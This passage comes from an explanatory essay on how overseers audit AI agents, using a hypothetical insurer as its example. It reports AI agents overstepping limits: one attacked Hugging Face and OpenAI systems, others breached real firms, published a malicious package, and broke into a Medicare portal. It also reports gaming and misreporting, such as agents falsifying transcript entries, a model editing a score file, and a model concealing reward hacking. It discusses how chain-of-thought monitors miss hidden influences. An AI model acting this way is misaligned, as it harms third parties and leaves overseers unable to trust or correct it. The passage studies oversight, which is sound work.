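On the second visit they drew 100 messages and judged that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face. They could find the writers of only three of those 15. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found the writers of six. It then did the same for about 300 messages about the attack and found the writers of a quarter of them. The transcripts held roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

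OpenAI had chosen those transcripts by searching for various signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, it used a much simpler rule and supplied the ExploitGym transcripts from July 7 to 13 that mentioned the message board's location. The researchers drew another 100 messages. This time they traced 93 to the exact action and six to an agent or its script without finding the action. One remained unexplained.

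From this, Wijk and colleagues estimate that the agents in the larger set were responsible for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90 percent of it. The two figures differ because many transcripts lacked short stretches or ended early. With a sample of 100, a result of 93 is compatible with a true share from about 86 to 97 percent. A separate estimate of the activity lost from transcripts when agents' workspaces restarted was 3 or 4 percent, which is consistent with these figures.

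The estimate covers only the main board, not all the agents' communication. OpenAI thought the board held at least 95 percent of the messages agents sent through the software service, and the researchers found this plausible but didn't check it carefully. Agents also shared some files through outside services. OpenAI copied the board on July 20, a day after agents had gained broad control of the computers it ran on. The researchers therefore can't rule out that agents altered the messages in some important way, though they think it unlikely.

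The extra transcripts also changed the findings. The researchers learned only on the third visit that about 7 percent of the transcripts contained some falsified entries. All the cases they found were small, though they admit they might have missed better-hidden ones. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors receive. Both statements could be true if those monitors receive a different record from the one the researchers were given, or if OpenAI was describing other attempts, but neither report resolves this.

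An auditor could use the same sampling to check claimants' refusal letters against the invented insurer's records. If she drew 100 letters at random and found a transcript for every one, probably fewer than 3 percent of all refusals would lack a transcript. If 3 percent did lack one, she would have only a 5 percent chance of getting that result (0.97¹⁰⁰). She would need a list of claimants from a more reliable source than the insurer's agent logs, or refusals by an unlisted agent might never enter the sample.

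### Analysts that nobody fully trusted

Wijk and colleagues describe most of the transcripts as very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Suppose the average was only two million. At three-quarters of a word per token and 500 words per page, 1,300 transcripts would fill about 3.9 million pages, nearly as much as the invented insurer's agents produce in a year.

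The three researchers had six days, so they gave nearly all the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. They ran twelve searches over the full set of transcripts, each for one kind of behavior, such as attempts to deceive people. In each search, the model picked out the most relevant passages and rated them from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the best examples and wrote up conclusions. The researchers read some passages themselves, usually ones these agents had pointed out.

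They estimate that the work used about $400,000 of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI provided the credits free and raised their usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, reading them all twelve times would take 13 hours at the lower limit and less than an hour and a half at the higher one. OpenAI also had to switch off some safeguards, because filters meant to stop people from using the model for hacking interfered with the analysis. A regulator using the public version of the model would have had none of these concessions.

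The analysts worked fast and made mistakes that the researchers did not always catch quickly. One left a large amount of data out of a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception did not find the falsified entries, and the later search that found them still missed at least one case.

The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository under a harmless-sounding description, and the analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated how worrying the behavior was.

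About 5 percent of the agents in the attack were themselves instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers saw no specific sign that their analysts were lying to protect the others, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. Using a model from another developer might have reduced this worry, though that model could have missed other problems.

Even with this help, human attention was scarce. The analysts produced well over a thousand pages, many of which were hard to follow and left out the most important findings. For three of the twelve searches on the final set, the researchers say they had no time to read and use much of the results.

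They think a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. But they also say a similar inquiry in the time they had would have been "completely infeasible" without AI. This fairly strongly supports Caputo's hope that AI will let outsiders query records too large for people to read. It also bears out the pessimists' worry that overseers will then depend on an AI they cannot properly check.

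Overseers' dependence on AI matters more for some findings than for others. If an analyst claims that a particular agent wrote a message, a person can check the transcript. The claim that agents rarely tried to deceive people is much harder to verify, because it rests on a search that returned only a few weak examples and may have missed others. Overseers using AI should probably trust the evidence it shows them more than its reports that there was nothing to find.

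### What OpenAI allowed

OpenAI chose the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13, and nearly everything the researchers read dated from July 7 or later. The agreement limited them to seven questions about the models involved, their instructions, what they did and why, whether they collaborated or hid their actions, and whether the test itself had contributed. It left out how training had produced the behavior and whether similar things had happened elsewhere. The researchers could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent a recurrence. Agents compromised more of OpenAI's internal systems on July 19, after the period ended.

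The outside researchers could not run the internal model that accounted for about 95 percent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had withdrawn the model from its own researchers too. The outside researchers could ask for data but could not directly access the systems holding it. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, while the private version had more than 100.

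Some readers objected to calling such an inquiry independent. They argued that investigators who hope to be invited back have a reason to be gentle, and that OpenAI gained good publicity without facing real scrutiny. Wijk and colleagues partly concede the point about incentives. They write that the risk of discouraging developers from bringing in outsiders influenced judgment calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. They accepted no payment apart from the credits.

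OpenAI did supply more transcripts after the researchers showed that the original set was inadequate, and the additional transcripts produced some of the findings least flattering to the company. The researchers also state that, apart from the exceptions noted in their report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. By contrast, when METR later assessed Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

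On this evidence, the terms did more to restrict which questions the researchers could ask than to distort their answers. But they excluded questions that would matter to a regulator deciding whether to let OpenAI run such tests, such as why staff let a run continue on June 27. Three people who had read through the agents' records for six days were not permitted to investigate that decision. Forlini also notes that OpenAI's report omits the exact instructions it gave the agents. The outside researchers give only the gist, which was to use the intended flaw and no other.

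An overseer with legal powers could demand records without being invited to see them. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena over the incident, and that other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents. A subpoena can reach emails and internal decisions that the researchers could not examine. But it doesn't provide $400,000 of computing or nine cooperative specialists, and a prosecutor's office might struggle to make sense of the records it received.

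### From a test to an ordinary office

This was a test of hacking ability, and conditions differed from normal use in ways that made trouble more likely. OpenAI had turned off safeguards that its customers' agents have, some tasks had no honest solution, and some agents could keep working for days. The main model was a prototype trained to be unusually persistent. OpenAI says that in preliminary experiments after the incident, running a model with the instructions and software used in its products could reduce the model's tendency to attack computer systems outside its task more than a hundredfold.

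That comparison comes from OpenAI itself, and it concerns one kind of misconduct. Still, the July incident isn't a sound basis for estimating how often an insurer's agents will conspire. It is much better evidence about the work of reading agents' records after something goes wrong, because that work depends on the length of the transcripts and how the software stores them.

An insurer's records would be easier to make sense of in some ways. Its AI agents would mostly write ordinary sentences about leaks and policies, and an investigator could compare their decisions with the terms of each policy. Fewer of the agents would talk to each other. The 20-page transcripts imagined earlier are also far shorter than those at OpenAI.

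In other respects the researchers at OpenAI had an advantage over an insurance regulator. They knew that a break-in had occurred and roughly when, so they could work backwards from it, while a regulator may have only a suspicion that refusals have become harsher. They also had the models' raw written reasoning and help from the company that built the models, and an insurer that rents its model may be unable to provide either. An agent that is about to break a rule in a hacking test often reveals it in words such as "We've found other agents!", but the transcript of an agent that reads an exclusion a little too strictly looks like all the others.

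### Whose mistake was it?

An overseer who can follow what the agents did may still not know which of them caused a failure. If one of the invented insurer's agents treats another's tentative note about staining as a firm finding, the regulator needs to know which agent the insurer should fix.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models could work out from the records what caused a failure. The researchers collected failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents worked together. For each run, people marked the decisive error, defined as the earliest action that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. Models then tried to identify the responsible agent and the step where the error occurred. They read the whole transcript at once, went through it step by step, or repeatedly halved the part left to search.

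The best method named the right agent 53.5 percent of the time and the right step 14.2 percent of the time. Reading the whole record at once worked better for finding the agent, while reading it step by step worked better for finding the step. Some methods did worse than random guessing. At the best rates, an auditor examining 300 wrongly refused claims would identify the right agent in about 160 and the right step in about 43.

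TRAIL (Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from the evaluation company Patronus AI, required more detailed answers. Models had to give the location and type of each of the 841 errors that people had marked in 148 transcripts of agents doing research and programming tasks. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11 percent.

Both results are out of date, because they came from models far weaker than those of late 2026. Better procedures also help. In *AgentRx* (2026), a team at Microsoft labeled 115 failed runs and built a tool that works out the requirements for each step, such as using the date the customer gave. The tool then checks every step against its requirements and passes a list of violations to a model, which chooses the decisive one. The team reported that this method was about 24 percentage points more accurate at locating the decisive step than simply asking a model.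 The list would also help an auditor, because she could check each alleged violation herself.

In the more recent tracing exercise at OpenAI, models matched 93 of 100 messages to the exact action. But matching a message to its writer has one right answer, which the text can confirm, whereas blame depends on what would have happened otherwise. The researchers also sampled 30 agents and found that nine had at some point received work that led back to the same coordinator. They could follow a chain of instructions through the records, but this doesn't establish that the attack would have failed without that coordinator, which joined late and soon appeared to disengage.

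The auditor could sometimes find out by correcting the suspected step and rerunning everything after it. That is practical for one refused claim but would be very expensive for a week in which 1,200 agents influenced one another. In that case, OpenAI had also restricted access to the main model.

All these experiments also assume that the culprit is one of the agents. But in July, people had given the agents impossible tasks and a shared service, and other people had restarted the tests after a serious compromise. The earliest mistake worth correcting may have been the June 27 decision to let the run continue. That decision does not appear in any agent's transcript.

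## Do the records show why a decision was made?

An investigator who finds the step that went wrong will usually want to know why the agent took it. The transcript for the ceiling claim includes the model's chain of thought, but that text may not reflect the actual reason for the refusal.

A language model produces text one token at a time. For each token, it runs the claim file and everything it has written so far through many layers of calculation. Its written reasoning can therefore affect the decision, and on a hard problem it usually has to, because a single run through the layers can do only a limited amount of calculation. But every run also includes the claim file itself, so the claimant's surname can make a refusal more likely without appearing in the written reasoning. The refusal may also have been determined before the model wrote anything, in which case the reasoning is only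 a justification for it.

Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if its steps match the process that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains that this process is hard to interpret directly, so researchers usually look for behavior that doesn't fit the chain of thought.

### Planted hints

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint, such as a remark that a professor favored option A. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. The chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it,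 so a long explanation was not a sign that the model had disclosed the hint.

Those models are now old. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tried the same six kinds of hint on 12 models that anyone can download. The rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. So an insurer's choice of model could greatly affect what an auditor learns from the transcripts, as supporters of the third view would expect.

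These percentages depend on how the answers are classified. When Young classified the same 10,276 answers in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A simple keyword search also found that the models acknowledged hints in about 87.5 percent of their reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. An overseer who sees only the refusal letter may therefore miss an influence that appears in the transcript.

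### Influences that nobody points out

Bias in an office is usually subtler than a hint that gives away the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) had seven models make everyday choices and rate things such as job applicants and the urgency of medical cases. They then added an irrelevant detail, such as a patient's remark that Mercury was in retrograde. They gave a second model the reasoning, told it which detail to look for, and asked it to judge whether that detail had played a part. For the three Claude models, the second model received only a summary of the reasoning.

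In the everyday choices, the second model detected the influence in only 16 percent of the cases where the detail had changed the decision. The rate fell to 5 percent when the researchers added an instruction like one a developer might use to reduce such bias, though the detail still changed decisions. An insurer that tells its agents to ignore irrelevant details could end up with agents that still respond to those details but no longer mention them.

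A model's written reasoning can leave out factors that influenced its answer, even when the model needs that reasoning to reach the answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested small open models on a hard medical-diagnosis task. They looked at cases in which the model had less than a 1 percent chance of giving the right diagnosis without writing out its reasoning. The patient's sex still influenced at least 19 percent of the correct answers, and the reasoning almost never mentioned it. Sex can be a legitimate factor in a diagnosis, but a doctor reading the reasoning wouldn't have known that the model had considered it. Bürger and colleagues suggest that a model may need written steps to convert laboratory values into familiar units, and then take the patient's age into account in a single run that leaves no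 trace in the text.

The text is more informative when the model needs several steps to work out the influence. Duzan and Cooper Stickland split one of their details into a chain of facts, scattered through the prompt, that the model had to connect. Detection in the everyday choices rose from 12 to 51 percent, but the text still left about half of the influenced decisions unexplained.

Bürger and colleagues calculate their "at least" figure in a way that also works for the surname test described earlier. The refusal rate in that test fell by 2.6 points from 23 percent, and dividing 2.6 by 23 shows that the surname influenced at least about 11 percent of the refusals. The table adds a legitimate factor for comparison and invented figures for how often the agents' reasoning mentions each factor.

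| Factor | Refused with it | Refused without it | Smallest share of refusals it influenced | Refusals whose reasoning mentions it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistani surname | 23% | 20.4% | 11% | 0.5% |
| No plumber's invoice | 90% | 10% | 89% | 95% |

Here the written reasoning is a good guide to the influence of the missing invoice but nearly useless for detecting the influence of the surname. Bürger and colleagues stress that such experiments can't show whether a factor influenced any individual answer. This limitation matters a great deal to a customer who suspects that she was refused because of her surname, but hardly matters for the invoice, because an auditor who blamed the missing invoice for a particular refusal would be right about nine times out of ten.

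### Shorter explanations from a newer model

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that monitors could learn less from its chain of thought than from that of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the new model as better behaved overall, but better behavior doesn't help an auditor find out why one claim failed.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a second model read Astra's reasoning and answered questions about what Astra had done. The tests put no pressure on Astra to hide anything. The decline came mostly from shorter chains of thought that left out or weakened the evidence, and some were empty or nearly so. In a set of health questions involving a patient's opinion, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent rationale. Astra's final answers in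 that set acknowledged the opinion more often than the older model's had. Young's keyword search had found the opposite pattern, so an auditor shouldn't assume that the reasoning always discloses more than the final answer, or the reverse.

Astra may write less partly because it can do more reasoning without writing it down. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated how hard a mathematics problem Astra could solve without written reasoning, expressing difficulty as working time. The estimate was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warns that Astra's figure may be too high if some of the problems were in its training data. The institute could generally follow Astra's written reasoning but found more phrases with no clear meaning.

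OpenAI says it will need ways of checking models that don't rely on the chain of thought. It names "confessions", in which a model reports separately on its own misconduct, and monitoring of a model's internal activity. It also says it won't accept a further decline beyond some unspecified limit without new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations.

The text could become even less useful. Some newer models do part of their reasoning in internal states that they never put into words, and *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes it as unclear how much a monitor can still learn from them. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses "looped Transformers", which repeat some of the model's internal calculations before it writes each token. The safety experts who objected worried mainly that other companies would adopt the technique and take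 it further.

The insurer may not have the original reasoning anyway. According to product documentation that *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed in May, OpenAI gave customers summaries of its models' reasoning but not the raw text, and some Anthropic models left the reasoning out by default. Even the summaries can be missing, as up to 80 percent were when the AI Security Institute tested Astra on long simulated cyber tasks. An auditor who wants the raw text may have to get it from the model's developer.

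### Words the model hasn't written

An auditor might try to look inside the model instead. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a tool, the *J-lens*, whose results an outsider can read. As a model works through a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers. The J-lens estimates how much the pattern in those numbers raises the chance that the model will use each word in its vocabulary, now or later. The estimate is based on the pattern's average effect across a thousand texts. The auditor gets a ranked list of words the model is inclined to use, including ones it never writes.

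Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an example from the company's own checks on Claude Opus 4.6. Someone asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. As it typed the false figures, "manipulation" appeared on the list of words read from its internal activity. Such words sometimes play a part in producing the model's answer. When a model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" was on its list. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered six.

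The method has also detected secrets that researchers planted. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the software that scored it, and to conceal this. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among its top words even on unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", and never appeared for a comparison model without the secret goal. These tests are encouraging, but the researchers already knew the secret. An auditor at the insurer wouldn't know which words to look for, and an agent that checks claims for fraud should have "fraud" and "fake" on its list when it is working properly.

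The lists are also incomplete. For the ceiling claim, the auditor might see "stain", "old" and "refuse" without learning how the model connected them. The basic tool covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and some lists make no sense to anyone. Well-practiced behavior may not show up. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model identified a Spanish passage as French but still continued it in fluent Spanish. A bias learned in training might work in the same automatic way. Gurnee and colleagues recommend the J-lens as one of several auditing tools and don't claim that it is enough for monitoring. Anthropic studied mainly its own models, though a researcher at Google DeepMind has replicated some of the findings on another model.

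This falls well short of the standard for courtroom evidence. American federal judges admit expert testimony only if it rests on a reliable method that the expert has applied reliably to the case. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), they have considered, among other things, whether anyone has tested the method and how often it is wrong. There seems to be no published error rate for using the J-lens to establish why an agent made a particular business decision.

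Even with a low error rate, most flags could be wrong. Suppose a future version flags 95 percent of improper refusals and 2 percent of proper ones, and that 100 of an insurer's 40,000 refusals are improper. It would flag 95 improper refusals and 798 proper ones, so only about 11 percent of the 893 flagged refusals would be improper. That list would help an auditor decide which claims to investigate, but a court couldn't treat a flag as proof.

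The auditor would also need the developer's help, because the insurer's log doesn't contain the model's internal calculations. The developer could closely recreate them by running the text through the same version of the model again, if it had kept that version and the full text, including the reasoning.

### Four pairs of stockings

People aren't reliable about their own reasons either. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behavior by working out what would plausibly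 have caused it, much as an observer would.

In a later experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographed faces and asked which they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed people the face they had rejected, and asked them to explain why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps, and many gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

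Critics dispute how widely these results apply. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller (1978) pointed out that Nisbett and Wilson often compared groups of people who had each seen only one version of a situation, so a participant couldn't know what she would have done in the other. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) argued that the shoppers may have inspected the stockings from left to right and favored the last pair. If so, they were right that position itself wasn't the reason. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon (1980) accepted that people explain themselves badly in hindsight, but argued that what they say while working on a problem can be accurate. This is mildly encouraging for chains of thought, which models also write as they work, although the comparison between people and models is loose.

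Questioning can also help. When Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with the faces, an interviewer first guided some participants in carefully describing how they had chosen. These participants noticed 80 percent of the swaps.

So the claims handler is probably not much better than the agent at explaining why she found one photograph suspicious. But she doesn't need insight into her own mind to report what her team leader told her, and Nisbett and Wilson didn't doubt that people can report such events. When agents replace the handlers, overseers lose witnesses to events, which is probably more serious than losing the handlers' explanations.

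### When results are enough

Overseers often don't need to know why a decision was made. If the policy covers the ceiling damage, the insurer owes the claimant the money, whatever led the agent to refuse. A regulator who wants to know whether the insurer pays valid claims can have independent surveyors re-examine 500 refusals. A disparate-impact case also begins with evidence that refusal rates differ between groups.

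Some of the people who govern AI inside companies are shifting their attention from how a model thinks to controlling what an agent does, according to Elsayed and Jones, who interviewed ten practitioners and experts. In the same interviews, records of an agent's reasoning and tool use are called a "gold-mine" for debugging. The two views are compatible because an engineer can test a possible explanation by changing the instruction and seeing whether the error goes away, so a chain of thought that is right half the time still saves her work.

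Results are also limited, because they cover only the conditions that somebody tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests for years while exceeding the legal limits on the road. An overseer who knows why a system behaves well can better guess how it will behave in untested conditions.

### When someone has to give reasons

Sometimes the law requires an organization to give its reasons. An American lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons if she asks, and they must be factors the lender actually considered or scored. With a traditional scorecard, the lender can see which factors lost the applicant the most points. If an agent made the decision, a lender that copied the agent's chain of thought into its refusal letter would risk giving a false reason.

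Counterfactual tests may be a better source. If high debts raise an applicant's chance of refusal from 10 to 90 percent, the lender can cite them as a reason with some confidence, as with the missing invoice. In 2025 the EU's top court suggested something similar in the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that it might be enough to show how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company could show this without knowing what went on inside the model.

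American courts judge a government agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time, and they generally refuse to inquire into what officials were privately thinking. They ask whether the reasons are lawful and fit the evidence. A rationale written by an AI system could pass that test even if it didn't describe what caused the decision, and it would still give a person who lost her disability benefits specific reasons to challenge on appeal.

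Courts sometimes reject a stated reason as a pretext. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the government said it wanted to add a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting rights. Internal documents showed that the commerce secretary had decided to add the question much earlier, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Supreme Court found the explanation contrived. An agency with a language model can produce plausible reasons for almost anything within seconds, which makes the order of events more important. A court would want to know whether officials asked the model to decide a case or to defend a decision they had already made, and their instructions to the model would show this more reliably than its reasoning.

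Fraud cases usually depend on what somebody knew or intended, and so do some insurance cases. In many American states, a customer can win extra damages if the insurer knew it had no reasonable basis for refusing a claim, or recklessly ignored that possibility. When software made the decision, courts have looked for a person whose knowledge they could examine. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades that two computer programs had made at about 250 times the market price after a fault at Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. Quoine argued that B2C2 had known the price was a mistake. The court looked at what B2C2's programmer had known and believed, reasoning that his program would always do the same thing with the same inputs.

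The people who write an agent's instructions can't foresee its decisions nearly as well. A prosecutor would have a stronger case if she could show what they learned afterwards. Monthly tests might show, for example, that the insurer's agents were refusing valid claims for slow leaks. If a manager read the results and didn't change the instruction, his emails could help prove what he knew, regardless of what happened inside the model. If the insurer never ran the tests, she might struggle to prove that anyone knew.

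## Who tells outsiders that something is wrong, and how soon?

A prosecutor can't ask what a manager knew until someone gives her a reason to investigate. Pessimists worry that automation removes the people who do this. An insurer that replaces 60 claims handlers with four people running AI agents, for example, has far fewer employees who might call the regulator. Optimists reply that software can detect problems sooner than people do, and might report them too. How much overseers could lose depends partly on how often they learned of problems from employees.

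### Tips and who gives them

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for investigators, surveyed its members for *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), which covers 2,402 frauds they investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43 percent of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audits, while external audits uncovered at most 3 percent. Employees gave 55 percent of the tips, so their tips uncovered roughly 24 percent of all the frauds (0.43 × 0.55). Customers gave 21 percent of the tips and vendors 11 percent. The median fraud had gone on for 12 months before anyone detected it.

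Some of these figures favor automation. Automated monitoring typically caught frauds after about seven months, compared with 12 for tips. But it caught few of the frauds, and perhaps mainly the kinds that show up clearly in transaction data.

The sample isn't random, since members choose which cases to submit and can't submit frauds that nobody found. Most of the cases are also thefts from an employer, which generally wants to know about them, while an insurer that profits from refusing valid claims may not want to know about the refusals. Tips also often stay inside the organization. Whistleblowers who bypassed the formal channels most often went to their direct supervisor. After a fraud was discovered, someone alerted the board in only 25 percent of cases and the external auditor in 9 percent.

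In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds by large American companies. They drew the cases from shareholder lawsuits between 1996 and 2004, leaving out those that looked frivolous. For each case, they read about 800 news articles to work out who had first brought the alleged fraud to light. In about 30 percent of cases it was the company itself, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis.

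Employees found 17 percent of the other 152 cases, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, found 14.5 percent, industry regulators and the media 13 percent each, and auditors 10.5 percent. The Securities and Exchange Commission, whose job includes protecting investors from fraud, found about 7 percent.

The employees' share may be too low. Dyck and colleagues credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal with exposing the Enron scandal, and they acknowledge that employees might have secretly tipped off some of the journalists and analysts they counted. The evidence has other limits, since the companies were all large, the frauds are more than 20 years old, and most of the cases were settled without the company admitting anything.

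Employees come across evidence of fraud while doing their ordinary work, whereas a short seller has to go looking for it. Dyck and colleagues estimate that access to inside information made a potential whistleblower 15 percentage points more likely to reveal a fraud, although the effect disappeared when they gave more weight to the largest cases. When agents do the ordinary work, the evidence appears in their transcripts, and an employee may never see it.

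Employees who spoke up also often suffered for it. Of those who gave their names, 82 percent said that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Financial rewards helped to offset this. In health care, where an employee who exposes fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered, employees revealed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries.

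If these studies are roughly right, an overseer who stopped receiving employee tips would lose perhaps a fifth or a quarter of the discoveries. The loss would be smaller where customers can see the harm themselves, as claimants can when the insurer refuses to pay, and larger for misconduct visible only inside the company.

### An email from Tallinn

Howard Wilkinson ran the trading unit at the Estonian branch of Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank. In 2013 he looked up one of the branch's customers, a British partnership, in the UK's public company register. Its filings described it as dormant, but he knew that large sums were moving through its account at the bank. That December he emailed senior people in Copenhagen to say that the branch was knowingly dealing with criminals. He sent further reports and left in 2014.

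The bank's internal auditors confirmed serious problems within weeks, but the public didn't learn the full scale until September 2018. That month, a law firm hired by the bank reported that about €200 billion had flowed through the branch's accounts for foreign customers between 2007 and 2015, and that a large part of it was suspicious. Danske pleaded guilty in the United States in 2022 and agreed to pay about $2 billion.

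The case offers evidence for both optimists and pessimists. Anybody could have checked the register, and software could have compared every customer's accounts with it overnight. But at the time, headquarters could see little of what happened at the branch, which ran its own computer system and kept many of its documents in Estonian or Russian. It took an employee there to recognize that the comparison was worth making, and even with evidence, that employee could not get the bank to tell outsiders promptly.

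### Four dates for each break-in

The incidents of 2026 give some idea of how quickly outsiders hear about misconduct by AI agents. The table shows three break-ins with dates for every stage.

| Break-in | When it happened | When the AI company knew | When it told the affected organizations | When the public heard of the AI's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, by OpenAI's agents | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20 | July 21 |
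| Three organizations, by Anthropic's models | From April | July 24 | July 27 | July 30 |
| Australian Medicare portal, by an OpenAI agent | June 18 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 24 |

The Anthropic incidents happened during hacking exercises run by a contractor, Irregular. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that in one exercise the fictional target shared its name with a real internet domain. Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.

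In another exercise, the model Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python programs, and 15 real systems ran it. PyPI's automated security systems removed the package after only about an hour, but people still didn't know that it had come from a test at Anthropic.

Anthropic began reviewing its records on July 23, after OpenAI's disclosure, and had identified all three break-ins by the next day, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic reports its AI models breached production systems of three organizations*. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in all. An investigator relying on interviews about events in April could hardly have worked that fast. But the evidence had been available for up to three months, and nobody had looked. Anthropic conceded that it could have done more to review its network logs and transcripts, O'Neill and Ghaffary report in *Anthropic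 AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

The Australian case took longer at almost every stage. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes how the agent failed to get non-public data from a health institute and then broke into a government portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found the break-in only in a later review of billions of runs, and its security team had documented the incident by August 12. The company found no sign that the agent had read patients' records.

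OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell the Australian government. During that time its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister and did not mention the breach. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating so that it could give a detailed account. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that it is "better to inform, even with partial information", as The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

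OpenAI's email went to a public inbox that the responsible agency checked once a day, and staff opened it almost 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office learned of the break-in nine days after the email. The government's own systems had not detected the break-in, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would examine why.

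Pessimists predicted that AI would also write such notices. At the inquiry, an opposition politician asked Kwon whether OpenAI had used AI to draft the email, and Kwon said he didn't think so. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, citing Guardian Australia, says that the legal and security teams had used AI for parts of it, and that people checked the final version and sent it. The email seems to have been accurate about the breach, so the main lesson is that a senior executive didn't know how his company had written it.

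In a similar incident, Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May, according to the Ukrainian news site Bzh.life.

### Faster than people?

Anthropic took about three months to discover its earliest break-in. OpenAI took about eight weeks to discover the one in Australia, and OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack within nine days. These times are all shorter than the 12 months that a typical fraud lasted in ACFE's survey, but the comparison is weak evidence for optimism.

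Three cases are too few for a meaningful average, and all three come from tests or training at AI companies, which keep unusually full records of what their models do. An insurer might record much less. The cases also differ in kind from the schemes ACFE measured. Employees actively concealed almost nine in ten of those schemes, whereas the agent in Australia was looking for an answer to a question about medical spending.

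We also know only about incidents that somebody found and disclosed. Agents capable of such break-ins haven't existed for long, so none of their break-ins could yet have gone undetected for several years. In October 2026 OpenAI said it was reviewing tests going back to November 2025. If that review found a break-in from the earliest month, the delay would be about a year, close to the human figure.

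Break-ins by human hackers are a fairer comparison. The security company Mandiant reported that intruders in the cases it investigated in 2024 went unnoticed for a median of 11 days. Hugging Face was reasonably quick by that standard, announcing its intrusion five days after it began. The other affected organizations did badly. The Australian agency learned of its break-in from OpenAI, and the two companies that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed theirs either.

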